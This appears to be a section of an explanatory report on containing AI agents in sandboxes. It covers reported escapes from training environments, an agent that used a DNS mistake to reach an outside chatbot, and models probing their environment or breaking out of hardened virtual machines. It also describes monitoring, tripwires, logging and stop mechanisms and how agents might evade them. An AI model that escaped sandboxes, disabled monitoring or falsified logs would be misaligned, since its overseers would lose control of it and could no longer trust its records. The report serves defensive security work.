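OpenAI made similar changes after the July incident. It now assumes that agents may take over any single task, service or machine. High-risk and untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can contact. That last change probably matters most, since The Stack traced the July escape to such a service.

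Two network layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, both would fail together 0.01% of the time. If one wrong setting could open both, they could fail together close to 1% of the time.

In August, OpenAI still planned to allow some research tasks live internet access, case by case. On September 20, an agent in training used a mistake in the DNS settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours more. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

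In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI had also set its strongest models to attack the new environment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is better to find such flaws in testing than during training, but they suggest that even a well-funded redesign will have holes at first.

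OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the resulting system. According to 日本時事新聞, teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the boundaries. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works where the models run, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having a stop button, and it also halts output if Control Room itself fails. Because the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, a faster switch in September would have shortened only whatever part of the delay came after the decision, so the automatic stop matters too.

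The 20-agent team can build a simpler version, since its server can suspend every guest within seconds. The team should suspend the guests as well as cut off the model, because a script that an agent has already started may keep running without the model.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after finding that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

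### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 sandboxing toolkit for testing AI models separates isolation into limits on the tools a model can use, protection of the host and control of network access. The 20-agent team began with good protection for the host's kernel but poor control of the network. Its virtual machines already met the NCSC's advice to use at least a hypervisor.

Other official work covers issues that sandboxing can't resolve. Anthropic refers companies to a project on agents' identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards agency, and to guidance on adopting agents from six government agencies, led by Australia's cybersecurity center. The NIST project is directly relevant to whether the team gives agents their own identities or lets them use a developer's permissions.

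### Seeing inside a sealed machine

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers. It monitors them for suspicious programs and file changes, and some companies need it to satisfy their compliance rules. As companies found with Cowork, this software can't detect what an agent does inside a virtual machine.

Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. Investigators can use the logs to work out what an agent did, but not to stop a theft in progress. Anthropic advises other developers to plan for this problem early.

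An agent with guest root could disable monitoring software inside its guest, so the 20-agent team gets its most reliable records from programs outside:

- The proxy records each connection, with the time, the destination and the amount of data.
- The mirror records which packages each machine downloaded.
- The export program keeps every proposed change, including those that reviewers rejected.
- The harness records the commands that the model requested, if it runs outside the guest.

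These records don't show which program in the guest opened a connection or which files it read first. The team also needs logs from inside the guest, sent out as the agent works so that the agent can't rewrite them. Comparing the two may expose false or missing entries, such as a large upload that the proxy recorded but that isn't in the guest's log.

OpenAI is adding sensors to its host machines, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. The team could leave a fake password file in each guest and set an alarm for any attempt to use the password. This would cost almost nothing and should cause few false alarms.

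Logs also contain text that the agent wrote, which can include prompt injections. If the team uses an AI model to read the logs, that model therefore needs a sandbox too.

### What it costs

Suppose each of the 20 agents does six runs a day, for a total of 120. The numbers here are invented, but they illustrate which costs are likely to be the largest.

| Cost | Assumption for each run | Total per day |
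|---|---|---|
| Slower starts | 3 more minutes to prepare the machine | 6 hours of agents' time, or 18 minutes per agent |
| Repeated downloads | 1 GB of libraries | 120 GB, all within the company's own network |
| Review | 10 minutes of reading | 20 hours of people's time |

The team can reduce the delay by preparing one machine in advance and copying it, and the read-only disk image removes the repeated downloads. Review takes much more time, filling the working days of about two and a half people. But a careful company would review this code even if its agents had no sandbox, so it isn't fair to attribute all of that time to containment.

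Monitoring also uses computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring 20 agents would take as much computing as running four more. The estimate comes from training and testing, where the overhead varies a lot, so it is only a rough guide for a software team.

Adding isolation to a system already in use can be more disruptive than running the isolated system afterwards. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, and many were still waiting in mid-August. A team that starts with separate machines avoids most of this disruption.

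A sealed agent can't try a library that isn't in the mirror, read this week's documentation or reproduce a bug that appears only on a live website. OpenAI found that its models probed their environment most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken, so a tighter sandbox may cause more escape attempts, though each is less likely to succeed.

The agent needs an acceptable way to stop. The team can tell it to report what is missing, such as a library, and end the run. A person can then add it and start again. OpenAI is training its models to behave similarly by rewarding them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

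For tasks that need the web, the team could run a second agent in a machine with internet access but no source code or credentials, and have it return facts in a fixed format. Anthropic sees value in separating untrusted material this way, but warns against trusting an agent's answer more than the web page it came from just because the agent is your own.

### Does heavy isolation make agents useless?

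Strict containment makes agents less useful for some work, so AI companies loosen it. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model for their work, it leaves the isolated research environment. It can then use the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal systems, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that refusing such access means giving up more useful work as agents become able to do the job of a person or a team.

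The objection is much weaker for the 20 coding agents. They still have root access and can install libraries, start test databases and change any file in the project. They can no longer change other people's copies, but fixing a test rarely requires that. They can also work overnight without anyone approving each command, which would have been reckless in the original setup.

How much isolation makes sense depends on what the agent can do, what it could damage, and whether its users, such as Cowork's office workers, can judge its actions.

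| Work | What could go wrong | Reasonable design |
|---|---|---|
| A developer watches one agent edit a hobby project | The agent damages files that have a backup | A virtual machine with a mount of that one folder and no valuable credentials |
| Twenty agents work on a company's product | Bad code reaches customers, or source code leaks | The redesign described here |
| An agent investigates faults in a live service | It interrupts the service or exposes customers' data | Read-only access to the data it needs, with a person approving each change |
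| A laboratory tests its strongest model's hacking skills | The model attacks other organizations | No internet, no services shared between tests, independent network layers and a fast way to stop |

The right row can change when the model changes. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. A team that switches its agents to a much stronger model should check its sandbox again, even if the agents' tasks stay the same.

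The team could probably narrow the shared token's permissions and make the package cache read-only in an afternoon, with little effect on the agents' work. The export program and the separate copies will take longer because they need new software and new habits. Until both are ready, the agents can still change each other's files.
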